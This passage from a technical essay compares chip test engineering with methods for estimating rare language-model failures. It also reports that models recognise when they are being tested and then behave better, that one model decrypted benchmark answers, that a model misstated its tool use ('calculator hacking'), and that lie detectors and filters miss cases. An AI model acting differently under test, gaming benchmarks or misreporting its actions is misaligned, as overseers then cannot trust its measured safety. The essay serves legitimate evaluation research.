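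The savings were smaller for events with more parts. The best saving was a factor of 35 when three tokens had to appear in a given order, and a factor of 11 when they could appear in any order. For the most common events, training took far more compute than it saved. The training also needs a score that rewards progress toward a failure. Such a score is easy to write when the failure is a particular token, but someone would have to invent one for an agent that deletes important data.

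### Multiplying promising beginnings

Another approach leaves the model unaltered and splits a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains this with coin flips. A long run of heads is rare, but each run one flip shorter is less rare. If *F*₁ contains *F*₂, which contains *F*₃ and so on down to the failure *F*ₘ, then

P(*F*ₘ) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × P(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁).

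Suppose a rare failure happens only when a case passes five stages in a row, and a case that reaches any stage has a one in ten chance of passing it. The failure then has a probability of one in 100,000. A program can estimate each stage's probability from a moderate sample, then use the cases that passed as starting points for the next stage.

Language models suit this approach because they write from left to right, so a program can pause partway through an answer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers with equal weights that add up to one. At each pause, the program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in the sparse groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays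 the same.

Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous. The program might continue 50 copies drawn from those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and 50 copies drawn from the other 98. If five of the dangerous copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

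In practice the estimates were noisy. One test used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and counted toxic endings to one opening. The rate was about 1.2 in 100,000, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. Over 40 repetitions, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, compared with the 2.9 that plain sampling would give. That version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but a single estimate was still of little use because the standard deviation was larger than the rate itself. The improvement came from grouping answers by the model's internal activity early on, when the text itself gives little indication of the ending. When the program grouped them by a toxicity score alone, it did worse than plain sampling.

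Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this test. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, so it was less efficient than plain sampling here. A speedup reported for one model and task may therefore not hold for another.

Liu and colleagues report results on Llama-3.1-8B for failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. At the two higher rates, the spread of their estimates was at least as large as plain sampling would give with the same 1,024 draws. At 0.25%, the spread was less than half that of plain sampling, though they made only five estimates.

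*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the stages by how close an answer's representation inside the neural network is to those of known failures. Each stage keeps roughly the closest tenth of the answers. For jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), the estimated rates came within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

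The jailbreaks in this test weren't rare either. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied this by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. When they switched to another style of attack without recalibrating, the error was about 42%. *SCARCE* guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimate is less than 20 times too high. This gives a lower bound on the true rate, but a certifier needs an upper bound.

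### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

Scaled-sigma sampling, a chip-design method, measures how often a circuit fails when its variation is exaggerated, then extrapolates to the failure rate at normal variation. Logit-path extrapolation applies a similar idea to a language model and a less safe variant of it. It blends the two models' token probabilities in different proportions, measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, and plots the logarithm of the rate against the proportion. If the points lie on a straight line, extending the line to the original model gives an estimate of its failure rate.

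Reichherzer and colleagues developed a version called ALE that needs only one measured point. It places its blends on a scale α, where a model with safety training is at −1 and the same model before that training is at 0. Values above 0 exaggerate the difference. In their running example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the code's running time. At an α of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.

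A single failure rate gives a point on the line but not its slope. ALE gets the slope from the failures themselves. The failure rate *P*(α) is the total probability of all failing outputs, so the relative change in *P* is an average of the relative changes in their probabilities:

d ln *P*/dα = average of d ln *p*(*y*)/dα over the failing outputs *y*.

The program can calculate the right-hand side for every failure that it has sampled, because it knows the token probabilities at each step. If the measured rate is *P*\* at α\* and the slope is *s*, the estimate for the safe model is

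*P̂* = *P*\* e^(−*s*(α\* + 1)).

Suppose the rate is 12% at 4.5 and the slope is 1.7. The estimate is then 0.12 × e^(−9.35), or about one in 100,000. If the slope is 10% too low, the estimate becomes 2.5 times as high. As with scaled-sigma sampling, extrapolating over a long distance magnifies small errors.

Scaled-sigma sampling fits a curve whose formula is derived from the geometry of bell curves, whereas the straight line in ALE is only a pattern that researchers have observed. Scaled-sigma sampling also exaggerates every parameter at once, so it can find failures in any direction, while ALE moves only in the direction in which safety training changed the model.

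ALE did well in its first tests. Reichherzer and colleagues compared its estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, all on versions of Qwen3-8B and all about insecure code. For 37 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Each batch needed 1,024 labeled runs, plus a scan of unlabeled ones to decide how far to exaggerate. Some direct counts rest on as few as five failures, so chance variation in those counts may explain part of the disagreement. ALE also requires both versions of the model and all their token probabilities. The developer of a commercial model has these, but an outside tester usually doesn't.

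### Estimating from a model's internals

All these methods have to produce some failures, even if only in an altered model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has the more ambitious aim of estimating a failure's probability from the model's internal activity, without first finding an input that causes it. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out a simple version of the problem. The model always picks its most likely next token, and a tester specifies a distribution of inputs and tries to estimate how often the model will pick one particular token.

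*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the methods that Wu and Hilton tried. Some search for inputs that trigger the target token and reweight them. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations in the model's last layer on a sample of ordinary inputs. It splits each record into a part that points toward the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and some may trigger the token even if no input in the sample did.

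A memory designer similarly calculates how often two independent deviations will coincide in one cell, without having seen such a cell. The calculation is valid only if its parts are independent. Wu and Hilton's method makes its parts uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, and Parulekar and Liu report that the method therefore tends to overestimate how often rare events occur.

Their own method splits the event into stages, as subset simulation does, but moves through possible patterns of internal activity instead of texts. To keep the patterns realistic, it fits a distribution to the activity that ordinary inputs produce, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good that fit is.

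They also examine how to score such estimates. Suppose the true rate is *q* and the estimate is *p*. Wu and Hilton used a penalty called the Itakura-Saito loss, which equals

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, so the loss suits a tester who fears missed dangers more than false alarms. An estimate of zero costs infinity, however, and this makes it impossible to compare methods that sometimes return zero. Wu and Hilton got around this by adjusting the estimates with the help of the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's penalty is

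∫_q^p (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−*a*) d*t*,

where a small ε keeps the cost of a zero finite. The tester chooses *a*. Above about 1.5, underestimates cost more than equally large overestimates, and below it they cost less.

The choice of penalty affects which method does better. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. If underestimates are penalized heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its overestimates act as a safety margin, much like a pessimistic corner. A certifier should therefore choose the penalty before looking at the results. The models in these tests had only one, two or four layers, and each failure was a single token.

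### Failures that take an unexpected form

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model insults its users. The model calls them "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million, so the true rate is 11 in a million. The tester makes an altered model that says "numbskull" all the time but almost never "buffoon." Reweighting its outputs gives a rate of one in a million, 11 times too low. The sample looks reliable because every insult in it has a similar weight.

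Extrapolation goes wrong in the same way. The altered models fail mostly by saying "numbskull," so the extrapolated line follows that word's rate down to one in a million. The true curve levels off at about 10 in a million, where "buffoon" becomes the most common failure, but none of the measured points lies on that part of the curve.

This is the language-model equivalent of the circuit with a second failure region that the proposal never samples. Yang and colleagues show that the usual diagnostic, which checks whether a few samples carry most of the weight, can look excellent while the true *D* is arbitrarily large. Memory designers can at least expect a cell to fail in two mirror-image ways, but nobody has a list of the ways a model might give dangerous advice.

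Reichherzer and colleagues measured the effect on code that a model can get wrong in several ways. For each target, they calculated coverage, the share of real failures with the same program text as some failure from the exaggerated model. The table gives five of their twelve targets. An estimate of 1 would match the direct count.

| True rate | Coverage | ALE's extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch |
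|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting worked better than extrapolation when coverage was high. With no coverage, its estimate for one target was 77 times too low, and the 95% interval, 0.008 to 0.02, was far below the true value. Its estimate for another target was 11 times too high because a single rare failure happened to appear and received nearly all the weight. Extrapolation avoided the worst errors but was eight times too low on the third target. A tester can't calculate coverage in advance because that requires a sample of the real failures.

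Changing the definition of failure has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues set up several methods to count very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples, which raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. The two methods that sample from an altered distribution found less than half of the new rate because they had been set up to find only the worst stories. The weighted ensemble draws all its text from the original model, and the estimates from its best versions stayed within about 2% of the true rate. It can still miss an unexpected kind of failure if the grouping treats the early text of such failures as harmless, but the error then appears as random variation between repeated runs, not as a consistent undercount.

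Testers can reduce the risk by using methods that fail for different reasons. ALE reports a reweighted estimate from the same batch as a cross-check, and a large gap between the two estimates is a warning. Plain sampling is another check, because it treats all forms of failure alike. In the insult example, 300,000 ordinary replies would probably contain about three insults, enough to cast doubt on an estimate of one in a million.

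### From tested rates to deployment

The next table shows how far researchers have checked these methods against independent measurements. The lowest rates come from artificial events on very small models.

| Source | Models | Lowest rate checked | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Three small models, one with 20 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | Wrong answers in arithmetic |
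| Angell and colleagues | Five, mostly 1 to 8 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | Harmful answers |
| Yang and colleagues | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | About 1 in a billion | A chosen token appears |
| Liu and colleagues | 33 million parameters | About 1 in 100,000 | Toxic stories |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 1 in 400 | Harmful answers |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | A few in 100,000 | Insecure code |
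| Parulekar and Liu | One to four layers | About 1 in a billion | A chosen token is the most likely |

For realistic failures, the limit is about one in 100,000. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean 25,000 failures a day. To expect no more than one a day, the developer would need a rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

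The tests also used much shorter outputs than agents produce. Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason before they answer. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in one task, and the weights multiply over all of them. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations, but this requires a simulated user, which would add another source of error.

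Researchers will also find it hard to confirm that the methods work at lower rates. Checking an estimate of one in a billion to within 10% by plain sampling would take 100 billion runs. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing events whose true rate they could calculate from the token probabilities. Researchers can't calculate the true rate of harmful advice or deleted files this way, so they would have to judge an estimate that low by the method's record on failures common enough to count.

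## When does extrapolating from a sample go wrong?

A developer who has tested a model on 1,000 prompts may need to know what will happen when users send 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to forecast this, even if no test produced a failure, by extrapolating from the prompts that came closest to failing. The method uses only the original model, unlike those that extrapolate from an altered one.

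### Fitting a line to the ten worst prompts

The tester first measures the elicitation probability *q* of every test prompt. Two prompts may both lead to a refusal when the tester tries them once, although one has a *q* of one in a billion and the other one in 10,000. The tester then converts each *q* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *q*).

A riskier prompt has a higher score, ψ. A probability can't exceed 1, but ψ can take any value, so a straight line drawn through the scores never predicts an impossible probability.

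Next, write *S*(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, *S* is about 1/1,000 at the highest score and 1/100 at the tenth highest. The tester fits a line to the ten highest scores,

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

and extends it to the size of the deployment. The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds is the point where *S* equals 1/*n*, so

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *q* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

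Suppose the fitted line puts *q* at 10⁻⁶ for the worst 1% of prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the worst 0.1%. Collecting ten times as many prompts then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. Because the line is straight, every further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that one prompt in that number exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
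| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which statistical blockade also uses. The distribution of the highest values in large samples tends toward one of three forms, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln *S* is nearly straight at the high end. Nothing guarantees that ψ follows this form. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, then check how accurate the forecasts are.

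### How accurate the forecasts were

Their main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts per substance. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt was to draw one particular harmful sentence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others to stand in for deployment, then compared the forecast *q* of the worst deployment prompt with its actual *q*.

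Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in *q* itself was below 0.02.

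For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts, so the many harmless ones determined the shape of the tail. This fit underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. The gap was larger when forecasting the share of prompts whose *q* exceeds a high threshold, where the log-normal fit was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand and the line by a factor of about six.

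A single sentence is a narrow definition of failure. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would elicit the term in more than half its attempts.

In all these experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the deployment set was at most a thousand times larger than the test set. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to the billions that a popular service handles would mean extending the line across about six tenfold increases instead of three.

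### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the error of this forecast into parts. If the error is the forecast score minus the highest score that actually occurs, then

error = *T* + *C* − *G* + a remainder,

where *T* is a rank term, *C* a curvature term and *G* a term for rare groups.

The rank term is present even when the true tail is straight. The ten highest scores scatter by chance, which makes the fitted line too shallow on average, so the line reaches 1/*n* at too high a score. The size of this bias depends on how many scores the tester fits and how much larger the deployment is than the test. With ten scores, the forecast is too high for almost any ratio of deployment size to test size that a tester would choose. For a safety test, a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low. In the example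 above, averaging on the scale of ψ, a forecast from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 would put the worst prompt's *q* at about 6%, when the true figure would be about 2.5%.

The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. In the second case, the curvature term can cancel part of the rank term.

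The rare-group term matters most for safety. It applies when the deployment includes a kind of input that the test happened to miss. If a share *ε* of inputs belongs to the group, a test of *M* cases misses it, and a deployment of *N* cases includes it, with probability

(1 − *ε*)ᴹ × [1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ].

Suppose one input in 30,000 is a request in some rare format, and the model fails on half of these requests. A test of 1,000 cases has a 97% chance of containing none of them. In 90,000 uses, they appear three times on average, and the chance that at least one appears is 95%. The chance that these requests are absent from the test but appear in use is therefore 92%.

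The ten highest test scores then contain no information about the group. If the other inputs follow the line in the example, the forecast for the worst prompt will be about 6%, even with the usual overestimate, while the true figure is 50%. A better curve wouldn't help, since every curve uses the same ten scores. To have a 95% chance of including at least one request from the group, a tester needs 90,000 cases, as many as in the deployment.

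Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between ChatGPT and its users. They scored the conversations with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, and other tools. The scores included the length of a reply, its toxicity and the probability that it would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from 5,000 conversations to 50,000 were too high on average for four scores and too low for one.

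They attribute most of the overestimates to scores with an upper limit, such as toxicity, which can't exceed 100%. Near the limit, the tail bends downward but the line stays straight. They call this reverse occupancy because it is the mirror image of a missing group. The finding is only partly reassuring, because some of the scores, such as length, measure ordinary features of text rather than failures. The experiment also couldn't reveal a group too rare to appear in the collection.

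### Training a model to fail predictably

Since curvature and rare groups depend on the model, a developer can try to change the model instead of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum do this with a "forecastability loss". The training program repeatedly divides a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. It fits the line to the test set, compares the line with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared differences. On its own, this often made models predictable by making them worse, so Schwarzer and Niekum blocked any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk.

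They tested the method on a game in which the model knows a one-word password and must not reveal it. For each password, six of the 1,870 prompts contained text that a computer search had optimized to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually included none of these six, while the deployment set of 891 usually included some. On passwords held back from training, the method reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training against leaks made the password just as safe, but it reduced the error by a factor of less than 20 and changed the model's replies to unrelated prompts far more.

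On a model with 8 billion parameters, more than ten times as large, the improvement was only a factor of 1.4 over three runs, partly because the forecasts were already better. A more basic limitation is that the optimized prompts were in the training pool. The method can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but a developer can't put a group into the pool without knowing it exists. Schwarzer and Niekum say its use on naturally occurring rare groups is still an open question.

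### When use changes

Every forecast so far assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of what users will send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well that assumption held for ChatGPT. Their team at OpenAI takes conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts various kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and the team repeats the count on real traffic after release.

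The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results.

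| Misbehavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, a larger error than assuming no change would have produced. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, but among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8.

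To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. If the simulated software had matched the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large errors therefore came from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked over a few months. Even WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were of some use, with an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

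These results cover only one product over a short period, and only failures that occur at least once in several hundred thousand replies. Misbehavior rates also drifted while a single model was in service, often by more than they changed between models, though OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions at the same time. Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show what happens when a model gains new abilities and people use it differently. The simulation can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

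Users can also adapt to the model's responses. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, since all the prompts came from a fixed source. A real attacker can refine prompts that nearly worked, and other people can copy one that succeeds. In the earlier example, one input in 30,000 belonged to the risky group. If someone publishes the format of those inputs and 1% of users adopt it, the group will appear 900 times in 90,000 uses instead of three, and no one could have predicted that from the original sample.

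Chips face changing conditions too. They age, and a new program may heat the chip, strain its power supply or expose a design flaw like the Pentium's in ways nobody tested. But chip designers have some protection against unforeseen programs, because static timing analysis covers signal paths regardless of the input. A new program can cause a timing failure only by pushing voltage, temperature or wear beyond what the designers allowed for. Developers of language models have no comparable check that holds for every prompt.

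### Models that recognize a test

Under the same conditions, an ordinary chip performs the same for a tester as for a customer, but a language model may behave differently because the wording of a test is part of its input.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real users, and answered several questions about where each record came from. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. The exact scores depend on which questions were asked and which model wrote the replies in the real conversations.

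Williams and colleagues found an even clearer separation between tests and real conversations in OpenAI's traffic. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning often mentioned obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

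Recognizing a test affects the results only if the model then acts differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this on two of Anthropic's models with a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The comparison is clean because only one line differed, but it covers one task, and peralice calls the work tentative. The models were also told about the test, which is different from noticing it themselves.

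Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested affects their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

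Suppose a model fails on 1% of the inputs it classifies as real use and never on those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, its failure rate on tests will be 0.01%, and it will have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.1%. But if the model mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate in use is 0.95%, more than nine times the bound. Running more tests would not correct the error, because it would only measure the 0.01% more precisely.

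Recognizing a test can also distort measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reports that some alignment training at least doubled the test awareness of OpenAI's o3. A lower failure rate after such training could therefore mean that the model behaves better, recognizes more tests, or both.

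Tests built from real traffic are the most promising remedy so far for models' awareness of being tested. On three measures of this awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned being tested at least 67 times as often in conventional alignment tests as in real use.

Such tests are harder to build for agents, which read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on coding tasks from OpenAI staff and asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. When the simulator had no extra information, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When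 the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

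## What can screening remove, and what escapes it?

A manufacturer can ship fewer faulty items than it produces by testing each finished item and discarding those that fail. Chipmakers depend on this because customers expect nearly every chip they buy to work, while Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara (2005), in *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage*, put the typical yield of a new manufacturing process at 40% to 60%. A faulty item that passes every test and reaches a customer is called an escape.

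### From the wafer to the customer

Testing begins while the chips are still on the wafer. *Quality models and Yield analysis* (Tahoori, 2010) describes tests that check for gross defects such as leaking pins, measure electrical properties such as power and delay, and check whether the logic gives the right answers. Many manufacturers later run ordinary software on the chip. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical.

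Some chips work in the factory and fail soon afterward. In burn-in, the maker runs chips at raised voltage and temperature so that the weak ones fail before they ship. Outlier rejection removes suspect chips that haven't failed. For example, a chip that leaks 20 milliamps passes a 50-milliamp limit, but if its neighbors on the wafer all leak about 5 milliamps, it probably has a hidden defect, and a cautious maker scraps it. Noam Brousard of proteanTecs says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Chips Fail, And What To Do About It* that testing should also catch chips with so little margin that they may fail early in use.

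Chipmakers can still sell some imperfect chips. They can give a slow processor a lower speed rating, and they can repair a memory that has spare rows by redirecting requests from a bad row to a spare. Suppose a 64-megabit array has one bad cell on average and the cells fail independently. Only 37% of arrays are perfect, but if each has four working spare rows, at least 99.6% are usable. Without spares, a 99% yield would require cells that fail one hundredth as often.

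### How many faults get through

Nakamura and colleagues derive a formula for escapes that Williams and Brown published in 1981. Suppose a chip has *n* possible faults, each of which occurs independently with probability *p*. The yield *Y*, here the share of chips with no fault at all, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test with coverage *T* detects a share *T* of the possible faults. A chip that passes can contain only the other *n*(1 − *T*), so the defect level, or the share of shipped chips that are faulty, is

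defect level = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*(1 − *T*)) = 1 − *Y*^(1 − *T*).

With a yield of 50% and a coverage of 99%, the defect level is 1 − 0.5^0.01, or about 6,900 bad parts per million. Raising the coverage to 99.9% reduces it to about 690. If better manufacturing raises the yield to 90% while coverage stays at 99%, the defect level is about 1,050.

The formula assumes that all faults are equally likely and independent, that the test never misses a fault it covers, and that it never rejects a good chip. Real faults tend to cluster, so a bad chip often has several, and the test needs to find only one. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) extends the formula to allow for this. For a yield of 80% and at most 100 bad parts per million, Williams and Brown's version requires a coverage of 99.955%. If faults cluster as much as in de Sousa's example, about 99.88% is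 enough. The paper prints 99.55% and 95.5% instead, but those would let through about 1,000 and 3,900 bad parts per million.

A larger problem is that nobody knows the true coverage. Engineers usually calculate coverage for a simple kind of fault, in which a wire is stuck at zero or one. De Sousa points out that a test can cover every such fault and still miss others. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Special Session* that even a nominal coverage of 99% misses about 200,000 possible faults on a chip with 20 million gates.

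### Escapes in large fleets

Companies that run hundreds of thousands of machines have found many of these escapes. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor core that returned 1 instead of 0 when it calculated 1.1⁻³ and rounded down to a whole number. As a result, a decompression program cut some files short. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the program finishes normally and reports no error. Google described similar faulty cores the same year. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* puts the rate at the two companies at about one affected machine in 1,000.

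Newer figures are no better. Meta (2025) still puts silent corruption at about one device in 1,000. Mitra and colleagues at Google estimate that about 5,000 chips per million prove defective over their lifetime, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. The newer platforms showed no clear improvement despite more factory testing. Among the bad processors that Google checked, the median rate of wrong results was equivalent to one every 51 days of continuous checking.

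Most of these chips were already in use when Google found them. On one widely used server platform, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines and later tests found 29%. Crashes and other suspicious signals led engineers to another 49%, and checks built into software services caught the remaining 10%.

Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to their makers for analysis, and picks the ones that look most informative. In 36% of these cases, the maker could not reproduce the fault. Another 29% had passed the maker's tests when new but later failed them, even though burn-in is meant to trigger such failures before chips ship. Gaps in the tests explained 28%, and the rest were damaged on the way back.

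Some faults appear only at a particular combination of voltage, temperature and clock speed, and checking every combination would take too long. Others depend on the data being processed. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SDCs in the Wild* that standard synthetic tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. They instead propose replaying the training job that exposed the fault, with the same data. They also find that corruption often begins later, as chips age. However, Mitra and colleagues doubt that wear is the main cause, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that about 80% of cases are believed to date from manufacture. Zheng and colleagues studied only 23 faulty GPUs, so their sample may not be typical.

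Mitra and colleagues also warn against stopping testing too early. Several times, a set of tests seemed complete because it found fewer and fewer bad chips, but further tests then found many more.

### Checking outputs one at a time

AI developers can screen individual outputs or whole models. Filters and monitors check each output while the model is in use. Filters block bad outputs, and monitors report them. Developers use release tests to accept or reject a whole model, and the decision applies to every copy.

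The table gives error rates for several output checks. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a detector that looks for signs of lying in the internal activity of a small open-weight model. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had older OpenAI models judge answers from models of similar ability. Angione and colleagues monitored two small image classifiers for errors caused by faulty hardware.

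| Check | Bad cases missed | Good cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector, strictest limit on false alarms | 65% | About 0% |
| Lie detector, loosest limit | 0.2% | 25% |
| AI checker, math answers | 21% | 27% |
| AI checker, leaked password | 18% | 5% |
| Monitor for hardware errors | About 4% | Under 0.43% |

The two lie-detector rows come from the same detector with different alarm thresholds. The better threshold depends on how rare lies are. Cundy and Gleave cite earlier detectors that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. Such a detector would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so 99% of its alarms would be false. An operator could perhaps regenerate 10,000 answers, but having people review them all would be expensive.

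Regenerating an answer is like switching to a spare row in a memory chip, but it helps only with random failures. If the failure is systematic, the filter can only withhold an answer.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss one bad output in 10,000. If they miss the same cases, both miss one in 100, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, if each filter misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

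*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If the correlation between filters is only 0.1, about one bad output in 900 gets through, 11 times as many as with independent filters. Correlated screens let more faults escape, even though correlation between timing checks raises a chip's yield.

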